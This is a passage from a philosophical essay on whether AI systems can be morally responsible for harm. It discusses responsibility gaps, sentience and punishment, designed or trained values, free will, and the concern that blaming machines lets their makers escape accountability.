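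Kiener then turns to an autonomous car. Carol designed software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both contributed to it and were both obliged to guard against crashes. So they are both answerable, and so is anyone else who meets the same conditions, such as a tester or a safety consultant. How much a person contributed may affect how strongly they are obliged to answer, but even a very small contribution leaves them answerable.

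In practice nobody can hold all these people to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

If Kiener is right, premise 1 is false for answerability but may still be true for blameworthiness. He describes Carol and Dan as faultless, so neither is to blame. He replies that if people reliably answered for the harm they helped to cause, it would be unclear what blame could add, and that those who believe in a gap ought to explain why we would still need blame. This is a good reply in the case of the lift, but it is less convincing for Sparrow's bomber, since the soldiers' relatives might accept that every engineer had taken care and still think the soldiers had been wronged.

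The handbook chapter goes further and argues that people can be blameworthy without control. Someone with epilepsy who chooses to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist has no control of the car during the seizure, but is responsible because he knew the risk and took it. The chapter says the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to this kind of reasoning, arguing that a tourist who knows muggings happen is not responsible for being mugged. Their example is not a close match, because the tourist risks only his own safety and the mugger is plainly to blame. A closer example is a careful driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail. Like every driver, he knowingly put cyclists at some risk, but we do not blame him. Knowing about a risk seems to make people blameworthy only when they should not have taken it. The chapter concedes that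 there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

That leaves harms for which no human is at fault, and not all of them are responsibility gaps. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and loses it when it falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, but this doesn't seem to leave a responsibility gap. The handbook chapter suggests that we could treat harm done by AI in a similar way. Engineers can often stop a fault from recurring without blaming anyone, and people can honour the dead with a funeral whether or not anyone is to blame.

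The deaths of the surrendering soldiers are worse than the loss of the Mars vehicle, and they also seem different in kind. If the bomber were just a device that had failed, they would be a terrible accident. They look like a crime because Sparrow describes a machine that knew the men were surrendering and chose to kill them for its own reasons. Anyone who uses that description to show that somebody should be blamed must also explain why the machine should not be.

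## The view that only a being that can suffer can be responsible

Sparrow denies that his imaginary bomber is responsible for killing the surrendering soldiers, because it cannot suffer. Many people share this intuition, and philosophers have offered two different arguments for it. Sparrow argues that a machine cannot be guilty because nothing we do can hurt it, so nobody can punish it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that something that has never felt pain cannot understand what is wrong with causing it. Both arguments depend on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad.

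### Punishing something that feels nothing

Sparrow holds that any fitting target of blame is also a fitting target of punishment. A guilty person may escape punishment, for example by fleeing the country, but punishing them would still be appropriate. He thinks it makes no sense to call someone guilty if we cannot imagine punishing them.

Sparrow thinks that nothing we did to a robot would be punishment unless the machine suffered, and suffered in a way that we found morally compelling. An intelligent machine would probably have states that work like desires, and people could frustrate them. Sparrow suggests that an army that paid its robots wages could dock their pay for minor offences. It could lock up a worse offender or send electric shocks through the sensors that register battle damage, and it could destroy a war criminal. But if a victim's grieving relative asked whether the machine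 had been punished enough, it would be no answer to say that its gears need oil or that it hasn't been able to play chess online.

Sparrow adds a useful test. Suppose we punish a machine and then discover that a different one dropped the bomb. If we really punished the first machine, we should feel that we have seriously wronged it and owe it something. But if the owner of a driverless taxi scrapped it for an accident that another taxi had caused, most of us would feel sorry for the owner rather than the taxi.

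The legal scholar Lawrence Solum had run into the same difficulty in 1992, when he asked whether the law could allow a computer program to be a trustee, someone who manages money or property for another person's benefit. A human trustee who invests carelessly may have to repay the loss, and Solum thought a program could do the same if it was insured. But insurers may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program for stealing from the trust.

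Solum therefore considered the reasons for punishing anyone. One is deterrence, but the program he had in mind could not steal, so there was nothing to deter. In a footnote, he acknowledged that a more capable program might start insider trading on its own initiative. Another reason is to educate people, but he wondered what anyone would learn about a trustee's duties from seeing a program switched off. He also wrote that the idea of such a program deserving punishment did not seem to make sense. His conclusion was more cautious than Sparrow's. If punishment is only for deterrence, a program might be responsible in a way that serves at least some of the law's purposes, but on a broader view of punishment he found the answer unclear.

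### Could frustrating its goals hurt a machine?

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) assume that an event is harmful only if it causes bad experiences, frustrates a desire, sets back an interest or lowers someone's quality of life, so a machine without feelings might still be harmed. They are willing to say that AI systems have desires, but they doubt that blame would frustrate them. Nearly all people have some desire that blame frustrates, but to assume the same about machines would be to project a good deal of human psychology onto them. They also think it is far from clear what it would mean for an AI system to have interests or a quality of life.

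Their point is about blame, and it doesn't apply to everything one might do to a machine. The imaginary taxi's main goal is profit. Calling it ruthless wouldn't reduce its profits, but if its owner locked it in a garage for a year, it would earn no money. If frustrating a desire is enough for harm, then this would harm the taxi.

Human cases offer some support for this. Someone whose friends betray her behind her back seems worse off even if she never finds out, so a harm need not be something the victim feels. But her life can go well or badly for her, and we can't assume the same of the taxi. A chess program that loses has failed to reach its goal, yet nobody feels sorry for it. Sparrow's test gives the same result. If a different taxi turned out to have run the man over, it is hard to believe that anyone would owe the first taxi an apology for keeping it in the garage for a year.

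Frustrating a machine's goals, then, probably isn't punishment in Sparrow's sense, though it might still deter the machine. Sparrow suggests in a note that deterrence also requires suffering, but this seems wrong. A penalty can deter anything that foresees it and acts to avoid it. A chess program will protect its queen, though losing it causes the program no suffering. Sparrow's argument therefore relies on a retributive idea of punishment, on which the guilty should suffer because they deserve to. Altehenger and Menges reject that idea because they don't think harming the guilty is good in itself.

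### If a machine could suffer

Sparrow believes that engineers will never build a robot that really suffers, but he accepts that such a robot could be responsible for what it did. It would have to make the same demands on our sympathy as other people do, and we would be responsible for how we treated it. Sparrow argues that this would defeat the purpose of sending it to war. Armies want robots so that their soldiers don't get killed, but if the robots were moral persons, destroying one would be as bad as killing a human soldier.

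If he is right, an army cannot have a robot that is both expendable and responsible. But the argument assumes that a machine that can suffer also loses as much as a person does when it is destroyed, which isn't obvious. A robot might hate being locked up and yet lose very little when a missile hits it, if a copy of its software made that morning was safe at the base. Philosophers would disagree about whether the copy was the same individual. If it was, the robot could reasonably take risks that we would not ask of a human soldier. It might still be wrong to build a being that can suffer and then order it into battle, but that is an objection to how people would be treating the robot, and it doesn't show that the robot would be innocent of the crimes it committed there.

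### The wish to punish

Even if no machine can deserve punishment, people may want to punish one. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that this wish will increasingly lack a proper target. He thinks strict liability or insurance can cover compensation, but a payment may do little to satisfy someone who wants the guilty party to suffer.

Danaher argues that as robots take over more activities, they will cause more harm, and the people they injure will look for a culprit who deserves punishment. The robots won't qualify, because they lack the moral capacities that culpability requires. Their makers usually won't either, since Danaher thinks retributive blame requires an intention to harm, recklessness or gross negligence, and an ordinary programming mistake involves none of these. He calls the result a retribution gap.

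Danaher cites several kinds of research to show that people are inclined towards retribution. People readily see an agent behind anything that moves unexpectedly. In experiments, they will punish someone who breaks a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and brain studies suggest that they enjoy it. Work by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley suggests that people base punishment more on how blameworthy the offender is than on what would deter others.

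People may already have tried to take revenge on machines. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. People reportedly attacked self-driving vehicles in apparent retaliation, and in one city near Phoenix they threw rocks at test vans and slashed their tyres. It is hard to know whether the attackers wanted to get back at the vans or at the companies that ran them.

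None of this shows that a machine cannot be responsible, which Danaher takes as a premise. His subject is the mismatch between what people want and what theories of punishment allow. He doesn't think the mismatch makes it wrong to use robots, or that closing the gap is urgent. One might also doubt that the wish to punish deserves much respect. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) attempts to discredit the intuitions behind that wish by explaining where they come from. If that works, a crash with nobody to punish frustrates some people but doesn't leave a demand of justice unmet.

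### Guilt without the capacity to suffer

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim that whatever is responsible must also be punishable. Companies look like counterexamples, because they feel nothing, yet people blame them and courts convict them. Solum noticed this too but thought it "by no means certain" that a company can deserve punishment. He also pointed out that punishing a company punishes its owners, and that punishing an AI system might do the same. The example therefore settles little until we know whether a company itself can be to blame, and not just the people in it, which is a separate dispute.

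A simpler objection is that people who think nobody deserves to suffer can still blame others. As Altehenger and colleagues point out, they can blame a person in the attributability sense by judging her cruel. Sparrow could reply that this is a weak kind of blame, and that the relatives of the dead soldiers are entitled to more.

Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers is a bigger problem for his view. He says that child soldiers, like autonomous weapons, make choices that their commanders don't control, but are not themselves responsible. Since children can obviously suffer, he attributes their lack of responsibility to a lack of understanding. He argues that they cannot understand the full moral dimensions of what they do, and so cannot understand the connection between their crime and their punishment.

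We can also imagine the reverse, someone who understands but cannot suffer. Suppose a man takes a drug that permanently removes his capacity to feel pain, fear, grief or boredom. A year later he poisons his aunt for her money. He remembers what suffering is like and knows that murder is wrong. Nobody can make him suffer for it, but it would be very odd to conclude that he is innocent.

Sparrow might say that we can at least imagine punishing this man, because he would suffer in prison if he had never taken the drug. But we can equally imagine a version of the bomber that suffers. A better reply is that the murderer is guilty because he once felt pain, and so understands what he did to his aunt. This may well be right, but Sparrow would have to give up the argument about punishment to say it. The question would then be whether a being that has never felt anything could understand that killing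 is wrong.

### Knowing what pain is like

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a being that cannot feel could not be morally responsible. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a conscious person but without experiences. Véliz's moral zombie behaves exactly as a moral agent would and can do good and evil, but feels no pleasure, pain, empathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms function like moral zombies.

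According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of her paper, Véliz holds that a moral agent must be both autonomous and morally responsible. In her view, both require a kind of moral understanding that comes only from having experienced pleasure and pain. An algorithm can contain a list of "values", with a numerical weight for each, but Véliz denies that it values anything on the list. Since something that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, she concludes that algorithms are not moral agents.

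The driverless taxi shows why this view is attractive. Its software might give a large penalty to injuring a pedestrian and a small one to scratching the paintwork. If an engineer swapped the two numbers by mistake, the taxi would injure a pedestrian to avoid a scratch. Nothing in it would register that this was terrible, whereas a person who knows what a broken leg feels like would almost certainly notice.

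Moral understanding does not seem to require having felt the particular harm in question. Most people who condemn torture have never been tortured, and a vet who does not know what colic is like for a horse still knows that she has a reason to treat it. Véliz can reply that these people have felt some pain and can work out from it what other pain is like. She can add that even the few people born unable to feel physical pain can suffer from loneliness or humiliation. Testing whether moral understanding requires any good or bad experience at all would take human beings who have never had one, and there are none.

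Some wrongs also have little to do with pain. If someone breaks a promise to a friend who has since died, or steals a small sum from a millionaire who will never miss it, nobody suffers, but most people would say the act is at least somewhat wrong. If such acts are wrong because they are unfair or dishonest, it is less clear why only a sentient being could recognize that. Véliz needs the further claim that someone who doesn't understand pain cannot really understand any moral reason. That might be true if fairness matters only because unfair treatment is bad for beings who can feel, but this is a substantial claim that many philosophers would reject.

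Altehenger and colleagues answer Véliz in a footnote. By their account, she holds that a system without sentience has no agency, desires or quality of will (the good will, ill will or indifference towards others that an act expresses). They reject all three claims. They say they lack the space to discuss her position in detail, but hope the rest of their paper casts some doubt on it. There they mainly argue that, on standard theories of desire, a machine can want things for their own sake. A healthcare robot that wanted to relieve suffering for its own sake would show good will, and a combat drone whose only desire was to kill people would show ill will.

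This reasonably answers the claim about desires but doesn't really address the claim about understanding. Altehenger and colleagues call their profit-seeking taxi blameworthy because its lack of any desire to avoid killing people explains why it drives over the man. They don't require it to understand why killing is wrong, so someone who agrees with Véliz that understanding is essential to responsibility will think their standard is too low.

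Kenneth Himma had argued in 2009 that a moral agent must be able to deliberate and to understand, and that both require consciousness. His condition is weaker than Véliz's because a being could be conscious without being sentient. A machine that consciously saw colours but never felt anything good or bad could meet his condition but not hers.

If deliberating means weighing considerations against each other and acting on the result, some machines may already do it without being conscious. Defining it as a conscious process makes consciousness necessary for deliberation, but doesn't explain why unconscious weighing isn't enough for responsibility. The same problem arises for "understanding".

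Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. Semler also argues that existing AI systems still do not qualify as moral agents, because they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally, and because their moral competence is minimal at best. Semler adds that a future machine that did qualify could not play certain roles in the moral community if it was not conscious. One can therefore deny that today's systems are responsible without taking a position on whether responsibility requires feelings.

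### If nobody can tell whether a machine feels anything

There is still no agreed test for machine consciousness. In 2023, a group of scientists and philosophers led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long compared AI systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. Philosophers who write about machine responsibility mostly make a similar assumption. In 2024 Altehenger and Menges wrote that existing AI systems, and those of the near future, "plausibly lack phenomenal consciousness", and in 2025 Semler also treated AI systems as lacking it. They used this as a premise in arguments about ethics and did not test particular systems. The 2023 judgement also concerns much older systems than those in use in 2026. There seems to be no good evidence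 that any current system feels anything, though nobody has proved that they all lack feeling.

If it remains unclear whether machines are sentient, those who think that only a sentient being can be responsible cannot conclude that every machine is innocent. They can say only that nobody has shown a machine to be guilty, though this weaker claim may be enough for most practical purposes. Evidence that a machine is sentient would remove one reason for saying that it could not be responsible, but it would not establish guilt, just as a child soldier's sentience does not establish the child's guilt.

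Sparrow's test for whether a machine suffers has also become less useful. In 2007 he required machines to express their inner states in ways that would establish that those states were morally real, which he thought very demanding. A language model trained on human writing can now describe distress fluently whether or not it feels any, so our sympathy for it is weak evidence that it suffers. This uncertainty is also a reason not to punish machines for now. If the machine feels nothing, then on Sparrow's view we have not punished it, and if it does feel something, we may be hurting a being that never understood what it did.

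## The view that a designed system is not the author of its acts

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that a robot might not be responsible even if it felt pain, understood why killing is wrong and could reflect on its own values, because it would owe those values to the people who made it. Sparrow and Véliz would have much less reason to deny that such a robot could be responsible.

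Hakli and Mäkelä chose this argument because the usual ones are easy to answer. When a philosopher says that responsibility requires a capacity robots lack, such as consciousness or emotion, roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers can supply every capacity a moral agent needs. They argue that this would still not necessarily make a robot responsible, because it also matters how an agent came to have the values it acts on.

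### Ann, Beth and the devil

The argument relies on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he has psychologists work out which values make Ann productive, then hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth knows nothing about this. She now loves working long hours, and when she reflects on her life she fully approves of it.

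Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, or self-governing, and that Beth is not, even though their minds now work the same way. If he is right, then to tell whether an agent's values are its own, we need to know where they came from as well as how the agent thinks now.

Unlike Beth, a newly built robot never had other values to lose. It more closely resembles the agent in another of Mele's cases, whom a devil creates with certain values already in place. Mele regards those values as compelled, even though the agent had no earlier judgement for the devil to override. On his account, an attitude is compelled only if the agent can neither get rid of it nor do anything that would enable her to. He makes an exception for people who arrange their own compulsion, which would cover someone who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent love of exercise.

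Applied to robots, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is responsible for acting on a value only if the value is authentically its own.
2. A value that other people or outside forces have compelled an agent to hold is not authentically its own.
3. A robot must get at least one goal from its engineers, or it would do nothing at all, not even learn.
4. The robot cannot get rid of that goal, so the goal is compelled.
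5. Everything the robot does is rooted in that goal.
6. Therefore, the robot is not responsible for what it does.

Hakli and Mäkelä contrast such a robot with a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, but after a couple of years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä find this story plausible about a human being, but wonder whether anyone could even imagine it about a robot.

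In 2016, Hakli and Mäkelä offered this to explain why people feel so sure that robots are not responsible, and did not claim to have settled the matter. They were more confident in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), which adds that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot bear even part of the responsibility for what they do together with people.

The 2019 version is supposed to be a conceptual point about all robots, but in a passage that Altehenger and colleagues quote, it relies on what is true "by practical necessity", which is a different claim. Whether a robot can get rid of a goal depends on how it works, and engineers might build one that could rewrite its goals. It would have to use some of its existing goals to decide which to drop, but the mercenary was in the same position, since his unease must have come from something he already cared about.

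### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a much broader conclusion. In his best-known argument, he gives four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish before he could resist it. In the last, Plum is an ordinary man in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

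In every version, Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. By responsibility, Pereboom means basic desert. He thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first version, and that no change from one version to the next is big enough to make Plum responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the last version either.

A robot looks a lot like the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed. But Pereboom's argument can't be used to exempt robots while still holding people responsible, because if it works, it exempts people too. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need Mele's view that some histories undermine responsibility and others don't. They have to show that engineering a robot's values is relevantly different from bringing up a child. They also have to resist philosophers who reply to Pereboom that Plum is responsible even after the manipulation, since those philosophers could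 say the same about a robot.

### Nobody chose their genes

Hakli and Mäkelä expect the objection that human beings did not choose their genes or upbringing either. They reply that only some kinds of outside influence undermine responsibility, and they think engineering a robot is closer to brainwashing Beth than to the way people ordinarily acquire their values.

It is hard to say what makes it closer. The reason can't be that somebody intended the result, because they accept that a compelled value need not come from an agent. It also can't be that robots are stuck with their first goals, because humans are in much the same position. Babies are born disliking pain and enjoying warmth. They didn't choose this, hardly anyone ever loses it, and it drives much of what they later learn. If a starting point like that undermines everything that develops from it, then it undermines human responsibility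 too.

Perhaps the difference is that people begin with many drives, which often conflict, so a person can side with one against another. A robot with a single overriding goal would have no competing goal to side with. This difference seems important, and it may be what makes the mercenary's change of heart believable. But the argument applies only to robots with one goal, and engineers could give a robot several conflicting goals.

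The comparison with genes and upbringing mainly supports the claim that robots could be accountable, the sense of responsibility in which we may sanction someone. An agent's history seems to matter most for accountability, as with Watson's cruel man who had a wretched childhood. But the comparison shows only that robots with the right capacities would be no less accountable than people. Someone who agrees with Pereboom can accept that and conclude that neither people nor robots deserve to suffer for what they do.

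In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues more broadly that Hakli and Mäkelä express an assumption that is popular among writers on machine ethics but false on every mainstream theory of responsibility. Free will theorists have long discussed imaginary people who seem not to be responsible because somebody designed them, and have replied to these cases in several ways. Gudmunsen argues that each reply allows engineers to build a responsible machine, though some would make this harder than others. For example, if only present capacities matter, engineers would just have to supply them, which Hakli and Mäkelä grant is possible. If history matters too, engineers might also have to leave the machine some room to form its own values. Gudmunsen's defence is not restricted to attributability, so it could also protect accountability.

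### Ruthlessness is ruthlessness

Altehenger and colleagues claim only that AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. They point out that philosophers who argue from manipulation are usually talking about basic desert. Pereboom's intuition, for example, is that it would be unfair to harm Plum for what he did. If Hakli and Mäkelä also mean basic desert when they talk about responsibility, they do not disagree with Altehenger and colleagues.

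But if Hakli and Mäkelä mean attributability too, they are claiming that a machine's acts cannot reveal anything good or bad about it, because it had no control over how it came to be that way. Altehenger and colleagues reply that we don't apply this rule to people. A taxi driver who runs a man over to save time is ruthless, whether he became ruthless in a bad home or because evil neuroscientists interfered with his brain. He is still ruthless even if his history might make it unfair to punish him, and calling him ruthless already expresses disapproval. They say the same of their profit-seeking taxi, whoever programmed it.

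This argument is convincing but limited. It is rather like the judge in *Erewhon* telling a man with tuberculosis that his illness is a fault in him whether or not it is his fault, although ruthlessness, unlike tuberculosis, is a moral failing.

If brainwashers had made Beth ruthless, one might still hesitate to attribute the ruthlessness to her. Her old friends could reasonably say that this wasn't the real Beth, and wait to see whether the character she had built up over many years returned. Nobody could say this about a machine that had been ruthless from the start, because it has no earlier character to compare with its present one. It may therefore be easier to attribute ruthlessness to the machine than to Beth just after her brainwashing.

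A manipulated agent also seems to remain answerable for what she does. If we ask Beth why she works on Sundays, she can tell us what she finds valuable about philosophy, and she acts on those considerations. A robot with all the capacities that Hakli and Mäkelä grant could do the same. We might think its reasons were terrible, but asking for them would make sense, unlike asking someone to justify their height.

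### Goals that come from training

Engineers often train a system instead of writing out what it should do in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a score, and actions that led to a high score become more likely. The system can end up behaving in ways that surprise its builders, so it seems wrong to say that they simply put its values into it.

Hakli and Mäkelä don't think learning makes a robot the author of its acts, because somebody has to supply the reward function, the rule that determines which results score well. They treat this rule as a goal the robot cannot get rid of. In a footnote, Altehenger and colleagues suggest that learning makes machines more like us. People start life with inborn desires, pick up new ones and become responsible along the way, so perhaps a machine that starts with programmed desires could too.

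Who is right depends partly on whether a system wants what its reward function rewards. One theory of desire implies that it does. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate the theory with Louis, who is dancing with Ella. She smiles when he steps back at the right moment, and the smile strengthens the connection in his brain between seeing her foot move and moving his own. According to this theory, Louis's wanting people to smile at him is the same thing as his learning system responding to smiles in this way. A computer game character that learns from a player's approval would want approval in the same sense. Altehenger and colleagues use the theory to show that machines can have desires of their own. But it also supports Hakli and Mäkelä's view, since engineers who write the reward function would be choosing what the machine most basically wants.

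Many systems, however, stop learning and being scored before anyone uses them. They keep the tendencies that training produced, which may not match what the engineers were rewarding. For example, a warehouse robot might score points in training for taking parcels to the loading bay. Every loading bay it sees in training has a green door, so it learns to head for green doors. In a new warehouse, where the green door belongs to a broom cupboard, it carries all the parcels past the loading bay and stacks them in the cupboard. If the robot has any goal at all, it is one that nobody intended to give it.

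Even so, the robot doesn't seem any more responsible for a goal just because nobody intended it. If Beth had acquired Ann's values from a blow on the head instead of from brainwashers, they would be no more her own. Training that goes wrong is more like such an accident than like a choice. The lack of intent may matter a great deal to whether we should blame the engineers, but it doesn't give the robot any more control.

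Training changes which human case the robot resembles. A programmed robot is like the Plum whom neuroscientists designed, while a trained one is more like the Plum with the strict upbringing, and most of us hold people responsible despite their upbringing. The resemblance would be closer if the robot chose some of its own lessons, since people partly shape their characters by choosing their friends and jobs. If learned goals preserve any kind of responsibility that programmed goals don't, it is accountability, and only to the extent that the machine could influence what it learned.

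### Purposes that belong to someone else

Deborah Johnson (2006) had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Computer systems*, she measures computers against a traditional account of moral agency and finds that they meet four of its five conditions. She thinks they cannot meet the remaining condition because they have no mental states. Even if we described them as having some, they would not have "intendings to act", which she says arise from an agent's freedom. A computer system's purposes come from the people who design and use it.

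Johnson still distinguishes computers from rocks and storms. Unlike a hailstone that dents a car, a program that rejects loan applications has a purpose, because its designers made it to sort people and a bank uses it to do so. Johnson says that computer systems therefore have intentionality, meaning they are directed at something, and that they belong within morality as moral entities but not as moral agents. In a later chapter, *Computer Systems* (2011), she says that they are "not, alone, moral agents". Since she denies that they are moral agents at all, her view would rule out every sense of responsibility, not just accountability.

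But what something is for can differ from what it is trying to do. A couple might have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm, but she may want to be a dentist. Similarly, the warehouse robot is for loading parcels, but it looks for green doors. Johnson could answer that the robot isn't really trying to do anything, because it has no mental states. That may be true, but then her argument depends entirely on the robot's lack of mental states, and it no longer matters who gave the robot its purpose.

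In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) makes a related argument about who starts a machine. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and build a car that differs from the design. Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for this car. But he denies that the robots decided to adapt, since their program already provided for it. He adds that a machine cannot object to being started, whereas an animal can receive a stimulus and not act on it.

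However, needing someone else to prompt you to act and give you a purpose doesn't generally excuse what you do. A hired killer may do nothing until a client pays him and names a victim, but he is still a murderer. He is responsible because he could have refused the job, so Calderonio's argument depends on whether a machine could refuse. Chatbots already decline some requests, but whether they choose to is a further question.

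### Whether a program can choose

Many people think an AI system can't act differently than it does. A computer that runs the same program on the same input from exactly the same internal state does the same thing every time, so it never seems to have any alternative. Chatbots usually add some randomness when they pick their next word, but a decision that depends on chance is no more under the agent's control than one that is determined.

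Human behaviour may be just as fixed by its causes. Most philosophers are compatibilists, which means they think we could have free will even if it is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves this way. Some compatibilists agree with Frankfurt that a free agent need not have been able to do otherwise. List, unlike Frankfurt, thinks a free agent must have been able to do otherwise, but he thinks this is possible for a deterministic machine.

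List's argument depends on the level at which we describe a system. The exact speed and angle of a tossed coin may determine how it lands, but the description "someone tossed a coin" fits both heads and tails. Similarly, we can describe a computer in terms of billions of tiny electrical operations or in terms of its beliefs and goals. Many different electrical states can fit one description of its beliefs and goals, and some may lead to one action and some to another. So the electrical state can determine what the computer does next even though its beliefs and goals leave more than one action open. List thinks that choice belongs to the level of beliefs and goals, and that the alternatives at that level are the ones that matter for free will.

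A critic will say that this only hides the determinism behind a vague description, since a machine restarted in exactly the same electrical state would do the same thing. List replies that describing people as agents who choose is often the only way to explain what they do, so the description isn't vague or second best. Nobody could explain an election by tracking every voter's neurons. This reply may not satisfy people who think free will needs a future that is open at every level. But if human brains turn out to be deterministic, they would have to deny that people are free as well, so they haven't found a difference between people and machines.

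List says that free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He mentions a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats, including ones nobody defined in advance. To see what his conditions involve, suppose the drone follows an unlit boat approaching a harbour one night.

The drone seems to be an intentional agent if it represents the boat as a threat and aims to keep threats out of the harbour. It has alternative possibilities if its beliefs and goals allow more than one action, such as following the boat, sending a warning or continuing on its route.

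Causal control requires that those beliefs and goals make the difference to what the drone does. List would test this in two ways. If the drone had not taken the boat for a threat, it should not have followed it. If it had taken the boat for a threat on a similar night, perhaps with slightly more wind, it should still have followed it. The exact electrical state of the drone's chips would fail the first test, because the drone would probably have followed the boat even if that state had been slightly different.

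For List, a system has free will only if treating it as an agent that chooses gives a clearly better explanation of its behaviour than not doing so. This rules out a thermostat. We could say that it "believes" the room is cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating, but we can explain it perfectly well without saying so, and he thinks the same is true of a chess computer. List regards a good explanation as evidence of a capacity, not as what the capacity consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On his view, then, whether a system has free will does not depend on how clever we are at explaining things.

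If List is right, design does not rule out free will. He points out that when judges ask whether a defendant acted freely, they don't require him to have controlled everything that formed his character. But this does not refute Hakli and Mäkelä. After the brainwashing, Beth still pursues goals, has alternatives and acts on her own intentions, so she meets all of List's conditions. Someone who thinks she isn't responsible for her new way of life can say that she has free will in List's sense but that responsibility requires more.

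List agrees that responsibility requires more, but he adds a different requirement. He thinks free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent also needs the capacity to think morally. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but they largely lack that capacity. His argument therefore removes one reason to deny that machines are responsible in any sense, but it does not show that they are.

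List also avoids claiming that any existing AI system has free will. Frank Martela went further in a 2025 paper that uses List's conditions. List reports that Martela argued that agents built on large language models already have "functional free will", which he distinguished from "physical free will". List broadly agrees with this approach but dislikes the distinction, because it could suggest that functional free will is inferior. In List's view, free will belongs to agents and not to their physical parts, so there is no physical kind to compare it with.

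Intentional agency is the condition most open to dispute for such systems. A language model may answer the same question differently when it is rephrased, which makes it doubtful that the model has stable beliefs. List notes evidence to the contrary, including a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models had learned fairly consistent representations of where places are and when events happened. But a model can represent where Paris is without having goals, so this evidence supports only part of what Martela needs. Even if Martela is right about the rest, the systems he describes are still agents only in the way that List's great apes are.

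## The view that blaming the machine excuses people

Many opponents of machine responsibility worry that if a machine can be blamed, the people who built, sold or used it will be able to escape responsibility. Suppose a driverless taxi really acted on its own beliefs and goals. The company that runs it might use that as an excuse, telling the woman whose leg was broken that the taxi had made its own decision and that engineers had already retrained it.

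In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr argues that AI is a tool built by people with their own interests, often commercial ones, and that we forget this when we treat it as a moral agent. It doesn't help that we say chatbots "hallucinate" and machines "learn". Wasserziehr points out that we have no tradition of calling industrial machines strong, even though they can lift far more than we can. He thinks that the more human AI systems seem, the easier it becomes for their creators to avoid responsibility.

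### "It was the computer's fault"

People blamed computers long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum listed this habit as one of four barriers to accountability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. The other three were that many people work on a system, so each can blame someone else; that everyone expects software to have bugs; and that companies claim to own their software but disclaim liability for how well it works.

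The encyclopedia also describes a fatal accident with an X-ray device mounted on a pole. A programmer wrote software that moved the device to whatever height the technician set, without considering that somebody might be in the way. One day a technician set it to table height while a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient. "The computer did it" would have been true in a sense, but nobody would have mistaken this computer for a moral agent. People can evidently use a machine as a scapegoat even if everyone agrees that it isn't responsible for anything.

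Some philosophers grew more worried when colleagues proposed holding software accountable. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders suggested counting a program as a moral agent if, at a suitable level of description, it interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and adapts. They compared such programs to search-and-rescue dogs, which can do good and whose owners can correct them when they do something bad, although we don't think dogs are responsible in the way adults are. Similarly, they thought, we could hold a program accountable by modifying or deleting it. They saw it as an advantage that people would feel less pressure to find a human culprit no matter what.

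Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, accept that we can describe the same system at different levels, but they think it is dangerous to use descriptions that hide the people behind the system when the subject is responsibility. If we describe a loan program only by the applications it receives and the answers it gives, we leave out the bank that chose the program and profits from it. Johnson and Miller want us to describe computer systems in ways that connect them to the people who make and use them.

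Their worry is also practical. If somebody ought to delete a misbehaving program, we still need to know who has to do that, who must make amends to the people it harmed, and who allowed it to run. Calling the program accountable doesn't answer these questions, and it may make people less likely to ask them.

### Dangerous but possibly true

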